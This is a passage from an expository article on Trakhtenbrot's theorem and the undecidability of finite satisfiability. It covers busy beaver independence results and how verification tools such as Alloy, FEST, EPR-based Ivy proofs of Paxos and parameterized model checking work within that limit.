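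A less ambitious verification tool could answer yes when a sentence is true in all structures, no when it has a finite counterexample, and either when it is false only in infinite structures, as "not Run(M′)" is. Trakhtenbrot proved in 1953 that no algorithm can do even this. Simpson's *Theorems of Church and Trakhtenbrot* (2001) gives a proof that needs only a small change to the sentence Run(M).

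Number all programs, and let P be a program that takes a number n and runs program n on input n. Let S(n) be the sentence "if this structure records a run of P on n, then the run halts with output 0". If the output is 0, the only structure that records the run is the finite run itself, so S(n) is true in all structures. If the output is 1, the run is a finite counterexample to S(n).

Suppose such an algorithm existed. We could then write a program that takes n, runs the algorithm on S(n), and outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no. This program has a number, e, so we can run it on e. If it outputs 1, then S(e) has a finite counterexample, so the algorithm must answer no and the program must output 0. If it outputs 0, then S(e) is true in all structures, so the algorithm must answer yes and the program must output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so no such algorithm exists. A tool that never gives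 a wrong answer on either kind of sentence must sometimes run forever or stop without an answer.

Perhaps a more restrictive specification language could express everything that first-order logic can and still be decidable. Jaakkola (2021), in *An Extension of Trakhtenbrot's Theorem*, rules this out for every fragment of first-order logic that meets three conditions:

- An algorithm can tell which sentences belong to the fragment.
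- Every first-order sentence has an equivalent in the fragment, where equivalent means true in the same finite structures.
- An algorithm can turn any two sentences of the fragment into a sentence of the fragment that is equivalent to both joined by "and".

For any such fragment, deciding which sentences have finite models is as hard as the halting problem. The equivalents are only required to exist, and there may be no algorithm that finds them, so the proof can't translate Run(M) for each M. Jaakkola instead uses one fixed sentence for a universal machine, and we can build that sentence's equivalent into the algorithm. A second sentence describes the machine's input, a string of digits. Equivalence over strings is decidable, so the algorithm can find the second sentence's equivalent by search. The third condition then lets it combine the two equivalents.

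The third condition is necessary. We can build a fragment by taking each sentence that has a model with n elements, writing it n times joined by "and", and adding one contradiction to the collection. An algorithm can recognise the members by counting the copies and checking all structures of that size. Every member except the contradiction has a finite model, so the decision problem is trivial, and the fragment expresses everything that first-order logic does. But it is useless for writing specifications, because engineers would need to know the size of a model before writing a requirement and would have no general way to combine two requirements.

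### What the Coq proof establishes

Dominik Kirst and Dominique Larchey-Wendling, in *Trakhtenbrot's Theorem in Coq*, checked the theorem with a proof assistant. They started from the Post correspondence problem, which involves only strings, because Turing machines and their description in logic are both awkward to formalise. An instance of the problem is a finite set of tiles, each with one string on top and one below. The task is to place tiles in a row, with repetitions allowed, so that the top and bottom read the same. For example, placing the tiles 0/01 and 10/0 in that order gives 010 on both lines. An earlier Coq proof had translated the halting problem into the Post correspondence problem, showing that no algorithm can tell for every set of tiles whether a solution exists.

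For each set of tiles, Kirst and Larchey-Wendling construct a formula that has a finite model exactly when the tiles have a solution. If the tiles have a solution of length n, the model consists of all strings of up to n digits, plus one element that stands for all longer strings. Conversely, any finite model gives a solution. The formula requires every pair of strings in a certain relation to be a tile or to come from a smaller pair by adding a tile. This chain of smaller pairs could go on forever in an infinite structure, but in a finite one it has to end, and following it back gives the row of tiles.

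They then translate the formula step by step until it uses only one two-place relation. This part took substantial work in Coq, though textbooks tend to leave it as an exercise. The result is a complete classification by vocabulary. Finite satisfiability, the question of whether a sentence has a finite model, is undecidable if the vocabulary contains a relation with at least two places, or a one-place relation and a function of at least two arguments. It is decidable if no symbol takes more than one argument and an algorithm can tell the symbols apart.

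Coq verified the translation, not the statement that no algorithm exists. Coq's logic is compatible with the assumption that every problem is decidable. The conclusion that no algorithm exists also depends on two facts outside the formal proof: the halting problem is undecidable, and every function definable in this logic without extra axioms is computable.

### A true sentence that set theory cannot prove

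For any sound proof system, one can construct a true sentence that it cannot prove. bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* describes a machine that lists the system's theorems and halts if it finds a particular sentence F, which means that this same machine never halts. (This is possible because programs can obtain their own text by a standard technique.) If F were false, the machine would halt, so F would be a theorem. But a sound system has no false theorems, so F is true. The machine therefore never halts, and F is not a theorem.

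Gödel's second incompleteness theorem gives a more natural example. It states that a consistent proof system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, which means it cannot prove that it never derives a contradiction. One such system is ZFC, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice, from which mathematicians can derive almost all ordinary mathematics.

Let Z be a machine that goes through all proofs in ZFC and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, then Z runs forever and "not Run(Z)" is true in every finite structure, but ZFC cannot prove that this sentence is true in all of them. ZFC can carry out the argument about rows and clauses above, so if it proved that Run(Z) has no finite model, it would also prove that Z never halts, and hence that ZFC is consistent.

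Z can be surprisingly small. In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson published a machine with 7,910 states that ZFC cannot prove to run forever. Their machine relied on a result by Harvey Friedman, who had not published its proof. By August 2025 the record was down to 432 states. As of early November 2026, BusyBeaverWiki's volunteer-maintained page *Logical independence* gives the record as 215 states, for a machine that Vladimir Reshetnikov presented on 21 October, the fourth record in eleven days. For the three smallest machines, the page links to proofs written for Rocq (formerly Coq) with help from AI systems. Accepting these three results therefore takes less trust that a program with hundreds of states contains no mistake.

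The 215-state machine searches for contradictions in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. The omission doesn't matter here, because ZF and ZFC prove that exactly the same machines run forever. The machine's table has 430 lines, one for each combination of state and digit, so "not Run(Z)" would be a long but printable sentence with 430 clauses of the kind shown above.

For very small machines, people have settled every case. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting machine with n working states takes from an empty tape. A five-state machine's table has ten lines, each with 21 possible instructions, so there are 21^10, or about 17 trillion, such machines. The bbchallenge collaboration proved that BB(5) = 47,176,870, and Rocq has checked the proof. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2025) reports that the group posted the paper in September 2025, and BusyBeaverWiki's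 *TMBR* (2026) reports that the ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing accepted it.

Finding the record holder is only part of such a result. One also has to prove that every five-state machine still running after 47,176,870 steps will run forever. Once this is known, finite satisfiability is decidable for the sentences Run(M) of five-state machines, since any finite model has at most 47,176,871 elements. (Busy beaver machines use a tape that is unlimited in both directions. For these, clause 3 has to let the head start on any cell, and an extra clause has to keep each move within the grid.)

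BB(6) is still unknown. According to *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, researchers from Google DeepMind and Cambridge used a system built on the language model Gemini to study six-state machines. For 11 previously undocumented machines, the system found arithmetic rules that summarise many steps at once and proved them in the proof assistant Lean. It is not yet known whether any of them halts.

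ZFC cannot determine the value of BB(215). Suppose ZFC could prove that BB(215) equals its true value, b. It could then also prove, by a very long but finite calculation, that Z has not halted after b steps. A 215-state machine that runs for more than BB(215) steps never halts, so ZFC would have proved that Z never halts, and therefore that ZFC is consistent. The smallest n for which ZFC cannot determine BB(n) is between 6 and 215, and BusyBeaverWiki lists a conjecture by Aaronson that it is at most 20.

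### Adding the missing axioms

ZFC cannot prove its own consistency, and adding "ZFC is consistent" as a new axiom gives a larger theory with the same limitation. The larger theory does prove that Z never halts, and so that "not Run(Z)" is finitely valid. But another machine can search the larger theory's proofs for a contradiction, and the larger theory cannot prove that this machine runs forever. Adding the consistency of the larger theory as an axiom only leads to a further machine. So does adding infinitely many axioms at once, as long as an algorithm can list them, because some machine can then search everything that follows from them for a contradiction.

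Set theorists study much stronger additions to ZFC than consistency statements, such as the axiom that there are arbitrarily large subtle cardinals, which are extremely large infinite numbers. ZFC with this axiom proves that ZFC is consistent, so it can prove that the 215-state machine never halts. In February 2026 Matthew House built a 493-state machine for this stronger theory. If the theory is consistent, it cannot prove that the machine runs forever. The larger number of states doesn't measure the theory's strength, because House started from the 432-state machine for ZFC, before the smaller ones appeared. According to BusyBeaverWiki, any theory whose theorems a machine can list, and which proves only true statements of arithmetic, cannot determine BB(n) once n is large enough.

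Every finitely valid sentence can be proved in some sound proof system, since we can take it as an axiom. Mathematicians can keep choosing stronger axioms, but a false one makes the system unsound, and no algorithm can recognise all the true ones. Taking every finitely valid sentence as an axiom would cover them all, but the result would not be a proof system, because no machine could check whether a given line of a proof is an axiom.

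## How do verification tools work within this limit?

No algorithm can determine for every sentence whether it holds in all finite structures, so a tool that checks statements about systems of any size must be limited in some way. It can search only for counterexamples and never confirm that a statement is true at every size. It can look for proofs that also cover infinite structures, but miss statements that hold in every finite structure and fail in some infinite one. Or it can accept only sentences of a form for which checking a few small sizes is enough.

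### Searching for counterexamples size by size

Alloy, developed by Daniel Jackson at MIT, is a specification language with an analysis tool that searches for counterexamples. The user describes a system in an extended first-order logic, states a property, and chooses a scope, which limits the number of elements of each kind. *Synthesizing Test Cases for Narrowing Specification Candidates* (2025) explains that the scope makes automatic analysis possible because the tool can then translate the question into a problem for a SAT solver.

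For three processes, the relation T ("holds the token") becomes three yes-or-no variables, one for each process. The relation N ("passes the token on to") becomes nine, one for each ordered pair. "For all x" becomes three conditions joined by "and", and "there is an x" becomes three joined by "or". The solver looks for values that make the description true and the property false. These twelve variables allow 4,096 structures, but ten processes need 110 variables, which allow about 10^33. Many of these structures differ only in the names of the processes, so the tool adds conditions that exclude most of the renamed copies.

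A program called Kodkod does this translation for Alloy. Nitpick, which also uses Kodkod, searches for counterexamples to conjectures in the proof assistant Isabelle, which can save users from trying to prove something false. Mace4, by William McCune, searches for finite models of first-order sentences and can automatically increase the model size until it finds one. Users often run it alongside Prover9, which looks for a proof of the same statement.

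Such a search is exhaustive within its scope. *CDDiff* (2014), which uses Alloy to compare diagrams of software designs, states that for a given scope k, the tool finds an example of size k or less whenever there is one. If the scope kept growing and time were unlimited, the search would find a counterexample to every sentence that has a finite one, but it would run forever on a sentence with no finite counterexample.

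The required scope can be very large. If M is the record-holding five-state busy beaver machine, the sentence "not Run(M)" is short, but its smallest counterexample has 47,176,871 elements, so a search through all sizes up to 47 million would miss it.

### Do small cases reveal most errors?

Jackson justifies small scopes with the small scope hypothesis. As *Using Alloy to model-check visual design notations* (2008) words it, a high proportion of specification errors tend to show up in a small scope. This is a claim about the mistakes people make, so the busy beaver sentence, which nobody writes by accident, doesn't refute it.

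Some well-known errors fit the hypothesis. The flaw in the Needham–Schroeder protocol appeared in a model with one run for each honest party, and two processes are enough to reveal the error in a token ring that fails to remove the old token. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) reports a more recent case from WGSL, a language for programming graphics processors from web pages. Alloy found flaws in the language's uniformity analysis, which checks that threads reach certain operations together. Searches at larger sizes found no more, so further flaws are less likely but still possible.

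In other cases, a badly chosen scope can mislead. *Alloy meets TLA+* (2016) discusses a model of hotel door locks in which only a room's occupants should be able to enter it. The model violates this property, but the violation takes five points in time to appear. A user who allowed only four would see no error and have, in the paper's words, "a false sense of safety". Five is still a small number, so the example is compatible with the hypothesis, but the user cannot know in advance which small number is enough.

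The hypothesis is least convincing for specifications that contain large numbers. If one version of a design lets a queue hold 100 jobs and another allows 101, the smallest example that distinguishes them has 101 jobs. *CDDiff* therefore treats such limits as the main case where scope matters.

Bounds can also interact in ways that users don't expect, which *Automated, Targeted Testing of Property-Based Testing Predicates* (2021) calls a major source of frustration. The paper represents a list as a relation between integer positions and items, and the bound on integers sets the number of bits. With three bits, the integers run from −4 to 3, so a list that starts at position 0 can have at most four items, whatever the bound on items is.

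The evidence in favour also has a selection problem. A search that stops at eight processes will miss an error that first appears with 40, so that error never enters the statistics about where errors appear. A fair test would need errors found in other ways, such as through failures in operation or failed attempts at a proof. The hypothesis is a good reason to run a small search first, but it doesn't justify treating a clean result as a guarantee.

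### Proving a statement for infinite structures as well

A proof in first-order logic covers every size at once. *A Dual-Engine for Early Analysis of Critical Systems* (2014) describes a framework that first searches for counterexamples to an Alloy specification within a scope and can then attempt a full proof with either Z3 or the interactive prover KeY. Z3 is an SMT solver, which extends a SAT solver with methods for equality, arithmetic and quantifiers. It runs automatically, but it may time out or return a counterexample marked "unknown" because it may not be real. KeY can handle harder proofs, but its success depends on the user's expertise.

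Both approaches prove only what is also true in infinite structures. For example, the sentence "every non-empty strict linear order has a greatest element" is true in every finite structure. In a strict linear order, no element is below itself, x < y and y < z imply x < z, and of any two different elements one is below the other. If the order is finite, we can start at any element and keep moving to a greater one as long as one exists. We never return to an element we have left, because it would then be below itself, so we eventually reach an element with nothing above it. The natural numbers are also a strict linear order, but they have no greatest element. The sentence is therefore finitely valid but not valid, and no sound first-order proof of it exists.

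An automatic prover usually assumes that the statement to be proved is false and looks for a contradiction. Here it assumes that there is some element c and that every element x has a greater one, written next(x). It can derive c < next(c), then next(c) < next(next(c)), and so on. All these statements are true of the natural numbers, so no contradiction ever appears. Mace4 would not find a counterexample either, because no finite one exists, so running both programs side by side would never produce an answer.

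*An Infinite Needle in a Finite Haystack* (Elad, Padon and Shoham, 2023) argues that many failures of automatic verification have this cause. *Experiments on Infinite Model Finding in SMT Solving* (Parsert, Brown and colleagues, 2023) reports that leading SMT solvers fail even on very small problems whose only models are infinite.

Provers can also fail when a proof exists. SMT solvers use rules of thumb to choose which values to substitute for x in a "for all x" statement, and Donaldson describes how renaming a variable or reordering some assertions can make a successful proof time out. Amazon Web Services reported that code in its production projects stopped verifying after small, seemingly unrelated edits. In its verified authorisation engine, this brittleness got worse as the code grew, until it delayed deployments.

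### Induction axioms

Elad and colleagues illustrate the problem of infinite counterexamples with a simple system they call the Echo Machine. It works in numbered rounds and can echo at most one value per round. In the first round, called start, it can read any value and echo it. In any other round, it can repeat a value that it echoed in an earlier round. The specification requires all echoed values to be the same.

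This condition is true of every reachable state but is not inductive. It allows a state in which the machine has echoed 7 in round 3 and nothing in the start round, and from there the machine could read 8 and echo it. To exclude such states, we can also require that every value echoed after the start round was echoed in an earlier round. If the rounds are natural numbers, we can then trace the 7 in round 3 back through earlier rounds that also echoed 7. We can't go back forever, so the machine must have echoed 7 in the start round.

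First-order logic cannot express that going back through earlier rounds must eventually stop. The usual axioms require only that the rounds form a strict linear order with start as the least element. They also permit a start round followed by infinitely many rounds that, like the negative integers, have no earliest member. Suppose the machine has echoed 7 in all of these later rounds and nothing in the start round. Every 7 has an earlier 7, so both conditions are true, but the machine can still echo 8 in the start round. This infinite counterexample prevents provers from confirming that the two conditions together are inductive, and a search for finite counterexamples finds nothing.

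Existing solvers complete the proof once they are given one more axiom, which states that if the machine has echoed a value, there is an earliest round in which it did so. This is an instance of induction and is true whenever the rounds are finite in number or are the natural numbers. The earliest round in which the machine echoed 7 must be the start round, since otherwise the second condition would give an earlier one. The machine has therefore already used the start round and cannot echo 8 there.

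Every property that a formula can express has its own induction axiom, so users have to work out which ones a proof needs. Adding all of them would still not let users prove every statement that holds in all finite structures, because Trakhtenbrot's theorem applies to any system whose axioms a machine can list, and a machine can list these.

### Finding infinite counterexamples

When a solver times out, the user doesn't know whether the proof is hard to find or an axiom is missing. Elad and colleagues therefore built a tool, FEST, that searches for infinite counterexamples and displays them. It represents an infinite structure with a finite number of nodes. A regular node stands for one element, and a summary node for a set of integers. Formulas that add and compare integers define the relations.

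For example, a single summary node is enough to represent the natural numbers, which have no greatest element, as the integers x ≥ 0 in their usual order. To check that this structure is a counterexample, the tool must confirm that for every integer x ≥ 0 there is an integer y ≥ 0 with x < y. An algorithm can decide any statement of this kind that doesn't multiply one variable by another. In the Echo Machine's counterexample, a regular node represents the start round, and a summary node represents the integers 0, −1, −2 and so on, all ordered after the start round.

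The tool fixes the number of nodes and a small stock of formulas, then writes a single arithmetic formula in which extra variables represent the choices, instead of trying such descriptions one at a time. Any solution to the arithmetic formula gives a counterexample. For the Echo Machine, the search takes less than a second.

Elad and colleagues tested FEST on 21 problems about linked lists and distributed protocols. It found an infinite counterexample for each, while the leading solvers Z3, cvc5 and Vampire solved none. All 21 problems were known to have such counterexamples, so the result doesn't show how often they occur in practice. But one problem concerned a published invariant that another tool had inferred automatically for Paxos, a widely used protocol. The invariant is inductive only if the number of earlier rounds is always finite, an assumption that was lost in the first-order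 model.

An infinite counterexample can't occur in a real system, but it shows that the proof needs another assumption. The user has to decide whether that assumption is true. No tool can find an infinite counterexample in every case where one exists. If a machine could list every sentence that has a model, finite or infinite, we could run it alongside Gödel's proof system to decide whether any given sentence is valid, which Church and Turing showed is impossible.

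Later tools also look for the missing axioms. *Axe 'Em* (Elad and Shoham, 2025) presents a prototype that finds induction axioms to exclude spurious infinite states and then completes the verification. *Induction in Saturation* (2024) builds induction into the prover itself. To refute a statement about a particular term, the prover adds an induction axiom that could let it conclude that the statement is false of every element. To reduce computation, *Bounded Quantifier Instantiation for Checking Inductive Invariants* (2017) limits how often the solver may substitute elements for x in "for all x" statements. The solver then produces finite models that grow as the limit rises, which suggests that an infinite model exists. *Proving Cutoff Bounds for Safety Properties in First-Order Logic* (Lotan, Frenkel and Shoham, 2024) presents a method that considers only finite instances from the start.

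### A finite model that proves safety

*Finite Model Finding for Parameterized Verification* (Lisitsa, 2010) shows that finite-model finders can also prove that a system is safe. The method describes the system by rules from which one can deduce every reachable state. If some structure makes all the rules true but makes "a bad state is reachable" false, then the rules don't imply that statement, so no bad state is reachable.

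A ring of processes can be written as a string such as 0100, where 1 marks the process holding the token. Under the first rule, every string made of a 1 followed by zeros is reachable. The second rule lets a 1 swap places with a 0 on its right, and the third lets the last process pass the token to the first. A string is bad if it contains two 1s.

A structure with three elements proves that no bad string is reachable. The elements are 0, 1 and 2, which stand for no token, one token, and two or more. Joining two strings means adding their numbers, with 2 as the maximum, and "reachable" is true only of the element 1. The starting strings have the value 1 and passing the token doesn't change the value, so all the rules are true in this structure. Every bad string has the value 2, so none is reachable. Since the rules cover strings of every length, this proves the guarantee for rings of every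 size. According to Lisitsa, the method can solve every safety problem solvable by regular model checking, an established technique that represents sets of such strings by finite automata. The method gives no answer when every structure that would prove safety is infinite.

### Sentences with a computable size bound

For some classes of sentences, the search for a finite model needs to go only up to a size that can be read off the sentence. The most useful class in verification consists of sentences of the form

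there are x1, …, xm such that for all y1, …, yk: B,

where B contains no quantifiers and the sentence has no function symbols, such as next in next(x). It may contain constants, which name particular elements. Logicians call this the Bernays–Schönfinkel–Ramsey class, and verification researchers call it effectively propositional logic, or EPR.

If an EPR sentence with m existential variables and l constants has a model, it has one with at most m + l elements (or one element if m + l = 0). To prove this, take any model, finite or infinite, and choose elements for x1, …, xm that make the rest of the sentence true. Keep these elements and those that the constants name, and delete the others. B was true for every choice of y1, …, yk from the original elements, so it was true for every choice from the ones we kept. It remains true after the deletion because it depends only on the relations between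 the kept elements, which haven't changed. The smaller structure is therefore also a model.

The argument fails for "every x has a greater y", because deleting elements may remove every y greater than some x we keep. In EPR, no "there is" comes after a "for all", so the elements we keep never require the deleted ones. An EPR sentence with an infinite model therefore also has a finite one, so a proof can no longer fail only because of an infinite counterexample.

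We can now verify the token system for every number of processes. A counterexample to the claim that each step preserves the guarantee would consist of a process a that passes the token to a process b, and two different processes c and d that both hold it afterwards. As a sentence, this is:

there are a, b, c and d such that for all x and y: if T(x) and T(y) then x = y; T(a); T′(x) exactly when x = b or (T(x) and x ≠ a); T′(c); T′(d); and c ≠ d.

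Treating a, b, c and d as constants gives the same bound. If the sentence has a model of any size, it has one with at most four elements. The method for one-place predicates gave a bound of 20 for the same problem. With one to four processes, there are 4,810 ways to choose the number of processes, which of them are holders before the step, and which ones a, b, c and d refer to. None of these makes the sentence true, so every step preserves the guarantee for any number of processes.

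A solver needs even less work, because it can replace x and y with the four names. As in the earlier proof about the step, c and d must then both equal b, which contradicts c ≠ d.

If passing the token doesn't remove it from the sender, T′(x) is true exactly when x = b or T(x). The sentence then has a model with two elements. Process a holds the token and passes it to b, and afterwards both hold it, so we can take c = a and d = b.

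The same bound of four applies if we also require N(a, b), so that processes pass the token only along existing connections. First-order logic with a two-place relation is undecidable in general, but sentences of this form remain decidable. Adding "every process passes the token to some process" would take us outside EPR, but the proof doesn't need that assumption, so we can leave it out.

Two other classes also have computable size bounds:

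| Class | Restriction | Size that is always enough |
|---|---|---|
| EPR | no "there is" after a "for all", no function symbols | m + l for m existential variables and l constants |
| Monadic logic | only one-place predicates | (k + 1) · 2^n for k variables and n predicates |
| Two-variable logic | only the variables x and y, which may be reused, and no function symbols | exponential in the length of the sentence |

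In monadic logic, n predicates divide the elements into at most 2^n kinds, and elements of the same kind are interchangeable. A sentence with k variables can't distinguish k + 1 elements of one kind from a larger number, so we can delete any beyond k + 1. Two-variable logic can express "for all x there is a y with N(x, y)", but transitivity (x < y and y < z imply x < z) takes three variables, so a two-variable sentence cannot require < to be an order. First-order logic is already undecidable with three variables.

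For all three classes, deciding whether a sentence has a model is NEXPTIME-complete. NEXPTIME contains the problems whose yes-answers have certificates that a machine can check in exponential time. For EPR, the certificate is the model. The model has few elements, but a relation with r places on s elements has s^r entries, and r may grow with the sentence. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve a NEXPTIME-complete problem. But relations in actual specifications rarely have more than a few places, so the models usually stay small.

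A class of sentences can be decidable without a bound on the size of its models. Two-variable logic remains decidable when we add "exactly one" and "at most one", although some sentences then have only infinite models. Elad and colleagues also identified a decidable extension of EPR that includes the Echo Machine and allows infinite models. In that extension, the bound applies to the number of nodes in a model's finite description.

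### Paxos in Ivy

Ivy, a verification tool for distributed protocols, uses EPR. The user writes a model and proposes an inductive invariant, and Ivy uses Z3 to check whether every step preserves it. In *Paxos Made EPR*, Padon, Losa and colleagues (2017) used this approach for Paxos, a family of protocols that lets several computers, called nodes, agree on one value. Nodes may stop, and the network may lose, duplicate or reorder messages, but it never corrupts them.

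Paxos proceeds in rounds, each of which has an owner. The owner first asks the nodes to join its round. A node that joins promises to take no further part in earlier rounds and reports its most recent vote. Quorums are sets of nodes chosen so that any two share at least one node, such as all sets with more than half of the nodes. When a quorum has replied, the owner proposes the value with the latest reported vote, or any value if no votes were reported. If a quorum votes for the proposal, the value is decided. The specification is that the nodes never decide on two different values.

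First-order logic cannot express majorities or integers directly. Padon and colleagues therefore represent quorums as a separate kind of element, with a membership relation and an axiom that any two quorums share a node. They represent rounds as elements of a linear order. These simplifications keep everything the proof needs and make it more general, because it covers every choice of overlapping quorums, not only majorities.

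The axiom about quorums has a "there is" after a "for all", so it is not in EPR as defined above. But EPR can be extended to models with several sorts of elements, here nodes, quorums, rounds and values. We draw an arrow from one sort to another whenever a "for all" over the first comes before a "there is" over the second. If the arrows form no cycle, we can still compute a bound on the model's size. For example, two quorums may require a shared node, but if nodes never require new quorums, we soon stop adding elements. With a cycle, we could keep adding new elements forever, as with next(next(c)).

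In the natural model of Paxos, the arrows do form cycles. The central condition of the invariant applies to any value proposed in some round. For every earlier round, every other value and every quorum, some node in the quorum must not have voted for that other value in the earlier round and must have since joined a later one. The condition therefore requires that for every earlier round there is a later round for which the node sent a joining message, which creates an arrow from rounds to rounds, and this arrow is itself a cycle.

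Padon and colleagues removed this arrow by adding a relation left_round(n, r), which holds when node n has joined a round later than r. Whenever a node joins a round, code generated by the tool marks all earlier rounds as left by that node. The condition then refers to a node that has left the round, without mentioning the later round.

Another cycle came from the rule that an owner may propose a value only if, for every node in some quorum, there is a joining message with that node's latest vote. A second new relation, joined_round(n, r), records that node n has joined round r but omits the vote. The tool then returned a counterexample with one node, two rounds, two values and one quorum, in which joined_round was true of the node although it had sent no joining message. This cannot happen in the protocol, but the invariant did not exclude it, and adding a condition to exclude it would have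 created a new cycle. The final verified model takes the votes from the record of actual votes instead of from the joining messages. The method requires a check that such a rewrite does not change the behaviour of any reachable state, and this check is also in EPR.

In "Paxos Made EPR", Padon and colleagues verified Paxos and five variants (Multi-Paxos, Vertical Paxos, Fast Paxos, Flexible Paxos and Stoppable Paxos), using the same two additional relations each time. They knew of no earlier verification of these protocols in a decidable logic, and no earlier machine-checked safety proof of Vertical, Fast or Stoppable Paxos. The proofs concern the design of the protocols, not any program that implements them, and they don't show that the nodes ever reach a decision.

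People still had to invent the invariant and the new relations. EPR makes it decidable whether a proposed invariant is inductive, but not whether a protocol is safe. The modelling language can describe any computation even if all its steps are in EPR, so no method can prove the safety of every safe protocol written in it. Padon and colleagues note that a safe protocol may have no invariant that can be checked in EPR, and that characterising the protocols that have one is an open problem.

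While a model still has cycles, users can limit the size of some sorts and leave the others unbounded. If limiting the number of rounds to four breaks every cycle, for instance, the solver can check the invariant for up to four rounds and any number of nodes. This finds errors before anyone spends time rewriting the model.

### Queries that can never return a result

The same limit applies to database systems. A database is a finite structure whose relations are its tables, and the core of the query language SQL can express what first-order formulas can. Before running a query, the system tries to replace it with a faster one that gives the same result. If no database could make the query return a row, the system could skip it.

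*Trakhtenbrot's Theorem* (Lanzinger, 2024), a set of lecture slides, shows that no algorithm can recognise all such queries, even for databases with a single two-column table. With several tables, one can write a query for any Turing machine M that returns a row exactly when the tables Head, One and so on record a complete run of M. A database that makes the query return a row exists if and only if M halts. The translation into graphs from the proof of Trakhtenbrot's theorem then reduces the tables to one.

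So no algorithm can decide whether two queries always give the same result. A query is equivalent to an obviously empty one, such as "all x that are in R and not in R", exactly when it never returns a row. Nor can an algorithm decide whether the results of one query always include those of another.

As in verification, restricting the language helps. In 1977 Ashok Chandra and Philip Merlin showed that equivalence is decidable, and NP-complete, for queries that only combine tables, select rows by equality and drop columns. Many everyday queries have this form. For the rest, database systems apply a fixed set of rewriting rules known to preserve the result, so they sometimes search large tables for rows that could not exist.

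## Can a system be verified for every number of processes?

Ivy can confirm that an invariant holds for any number of nodes, but a person has to find the invariant first. A fully automatic method would need only the design and the specification to decide whether the system is correct at every size.

Verifying a system for every number of processes is called the parameterized model checking problem. Its input is a specification and a recipe that produces a finite system for each size n, and the problem is to decide whether all these systems meet the specification. Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues, in *Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, survey the kinds of recipe for which an algorithm exists. Their recipes consist of process templates, which are finite-state programs that the processes run, and a sequence of graphs, such as rings of size n, that shows which processes can communicate.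 A search of the state space can settle any single size, however long it takes, so the difficulty comes from having infinitely many sizes.

### Halting as a violation

Apt and Kozen (1986), in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems*, a paper of three pages, showed that no algorithm solves the problem in general. Take any Turing machine M that starts on an empty tape, and build system n as follows:

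1. The memory contains M's state, the position of the head, every tape cell that the head can reach in n steps, and a counter that starts at 0.
2. Each step of the system carries out one step of M and adds 1 to the counter.
3. If M halts, the system enters a state called Halted.
4. If the counter reaches n and M has not halted, the system stays as it is forever.

The specification is that the system never enters Halted. System n is finite and does nothing new after n steps, so running it for n steps shows whether it is safe. It enters Halted exactly when M halts within n steps, so all the systems are safe exactly when M runs forever. An algorithm that could decide, for every recipe, whether all its systems are safe would therefore solve the halting problem.

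For the three-step machine in the proof of Trakhtenbrot's theorem, systems 1 and 2 are safe and all larger ones are unsafe. For its variant M′, which never halts, every system is safe. Checking system n takes only n simulated steps, so state explosion is not involved. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) uses the same construction with a different kind of machine to show that verification can be undecidable "even if all concrete problem instances are decidable".

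As with finite validity, a machine can list the recipes that produce a faulty system, but it cannot list the recipes whose systems are all safe. So no sound proof system can prove the safety of every recipe that is safe at every size.

### Many copies of one small program

System n in this proof is a single program with the number n built into it. Designers of distributed systems usually write one small program and run many copies of it. Esparza (2014), in *Keeping a Crowd Safe*, explains why the problem is still undecidable under this restriction if the copies are arranged in a row and can send messages to their neighbours.

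Each process simulates one tape cell. It stores the cell's digit, whether the head is on the cell and, if so, the state of M. To move the head, the process sends M's state to its left or right neighbour. If M halts, it has used only finitely many cells, so a row with that many processes reaches the halting state. If M never halts, no row does. The three-step machine visits only two cells, so two processes are enough for it to halt. In a row of any length, the head of M′ moves right until it gets stuck at the last process.

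The processes in such a row need identities. The instruction "send the content of x to your right neighbour" becomes "if i < N, send the content of x to process i + 1", where i is the process's own number and N is the number of processes. Since i differs for each process, the copies don't, strictly speaking, run the same code.

In 1988 Ichiro Suzuki proved that the problem is undecidable even for one-way rings with a single token, if the token carries a value that its holder can change. In these rings, only the holder can send anything, and only to the next process. Suzuki's proof simulates a Turing machine. Bloem and colleagues outline a later proof, by Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi, that uses a two-counter machine. This is a program with two natural-number counters and instructions to add 1, subtract 1 or test for 0. Such programs can simulate any Turing machine, so their halting problem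 is undecidable too.

The process that starts with the token is the controller and stores the current line of the program. Each of the other n processes stores one bit per counter, and a counter's value is the number of processes whose bit for it is 1. The instructions can then work like this:

- To add 1 to the first counter, the controller sends the token with the value "add to first". The first process with a 0 changes it to 1 and changes the token's value to "done", and the others pass the token on unchanged.
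- To test whether the first counter is 0, the controller sends "zero so far". Any process with a 1 changes this to "not zero".

After one lap, the token returns with the result, and the controller moves to the next line. If no process has room for another 1, the token returns without "done" and the controller stops. No counter can exceed n within n steps, so a ring of n + 1 processes can simulate at least n steps of the program. Therefore, the program halts if and only if the controller reaches the halting line in a ring of some size.

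The token's values let the controller use the whole ring as its memory. Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues (2013), in *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems*, note that a token with only two values makes the problem undecidable, even for safety specifications. The EPR proof that at most one process holds the token is still valid for every n, but no algorithm can decide the problem for every program that the processes might run.

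### Why a few small rings can be enough

If the token carries no value, the problem is decidable for one-way rings and most specifications of interest. Such a token is enough for Milner's scheduler, a standard example in which processes start their tasks in a fixed rotation. Each process waits until it has the token and any previous run of its task has finished, then starts the task and passes the token on.

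The method relies on a cutoff, a number c such that if all systems up to size c meet the specification, systems of every size do. Emerson and Namjoshi proved in 1995 that one-way rings whose token carries no data have cutoffs between 2 and 5. The cutoff depends on the specification but not on the program the processes run.

To see why, suppose that the specification concerns every pair of processes, for example "i and j never print at the same time". In a ring of 1,000, the other 998 processes can influence i and j only through the times at which the token arrives. These processes lie in the stretch from i to j or the stretch from j to i, and either stretch may be empty. The token enters a nonempty stretch, stays there for a while and comes out at the other end, just as it would if the stretch were a single process running the same program. So whatever i and j can do in the ring of 1,000,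 they can also do in a ring with at most one other process in each stretch. A violation in the large ring would therefore also occur in a ring of two, three or four processes.

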